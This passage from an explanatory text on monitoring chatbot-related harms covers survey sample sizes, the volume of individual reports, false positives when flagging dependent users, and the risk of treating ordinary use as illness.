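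Detecting a small effect takes a large survey. Suppose 10,000 American adults take part, half of them use chatbots, and 9% of users and 8% of non-users are depressed. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. But if chatbots caused a one-point difference, that would mean about 1.3 million extra cases of depression among American adults. Combining three years of answers would be enough to detect a difference of that size, but not to prove that chatbots caused it.

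### Costs, false alarms and ordinary use

Reporting every small harm separately would overwhelm regulators. If each of the four million bad conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025 had required a report, American officials would have received about 11,000 a day. Yearly totals and surveys are much more manageable, although adding survey questions costs money and may displace others.

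False alarms are a bigger problem when a law requires companies to identify harmfully dependent users than when it requires only an estimate of how many there are. Suppose 1,500 of a chatbot's million users are harmfully dependent on it. A test that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly. The company might then question or restrict thousands of people who had no problem. An estimate for the whole population can be corrected for a known error rate without anyone deciding which users are dependent.

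Monitoring could also treat ordinary use as an illness. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that its comparison of AI with pollution carries this risk, because AI can improve health as well as damage it, and moderate use may help where heavy use harms. A register that accepts only complaints cannot show such benefits. It might list a blind man whose chatbot reads his mail, while a survey could also record how well he manages.
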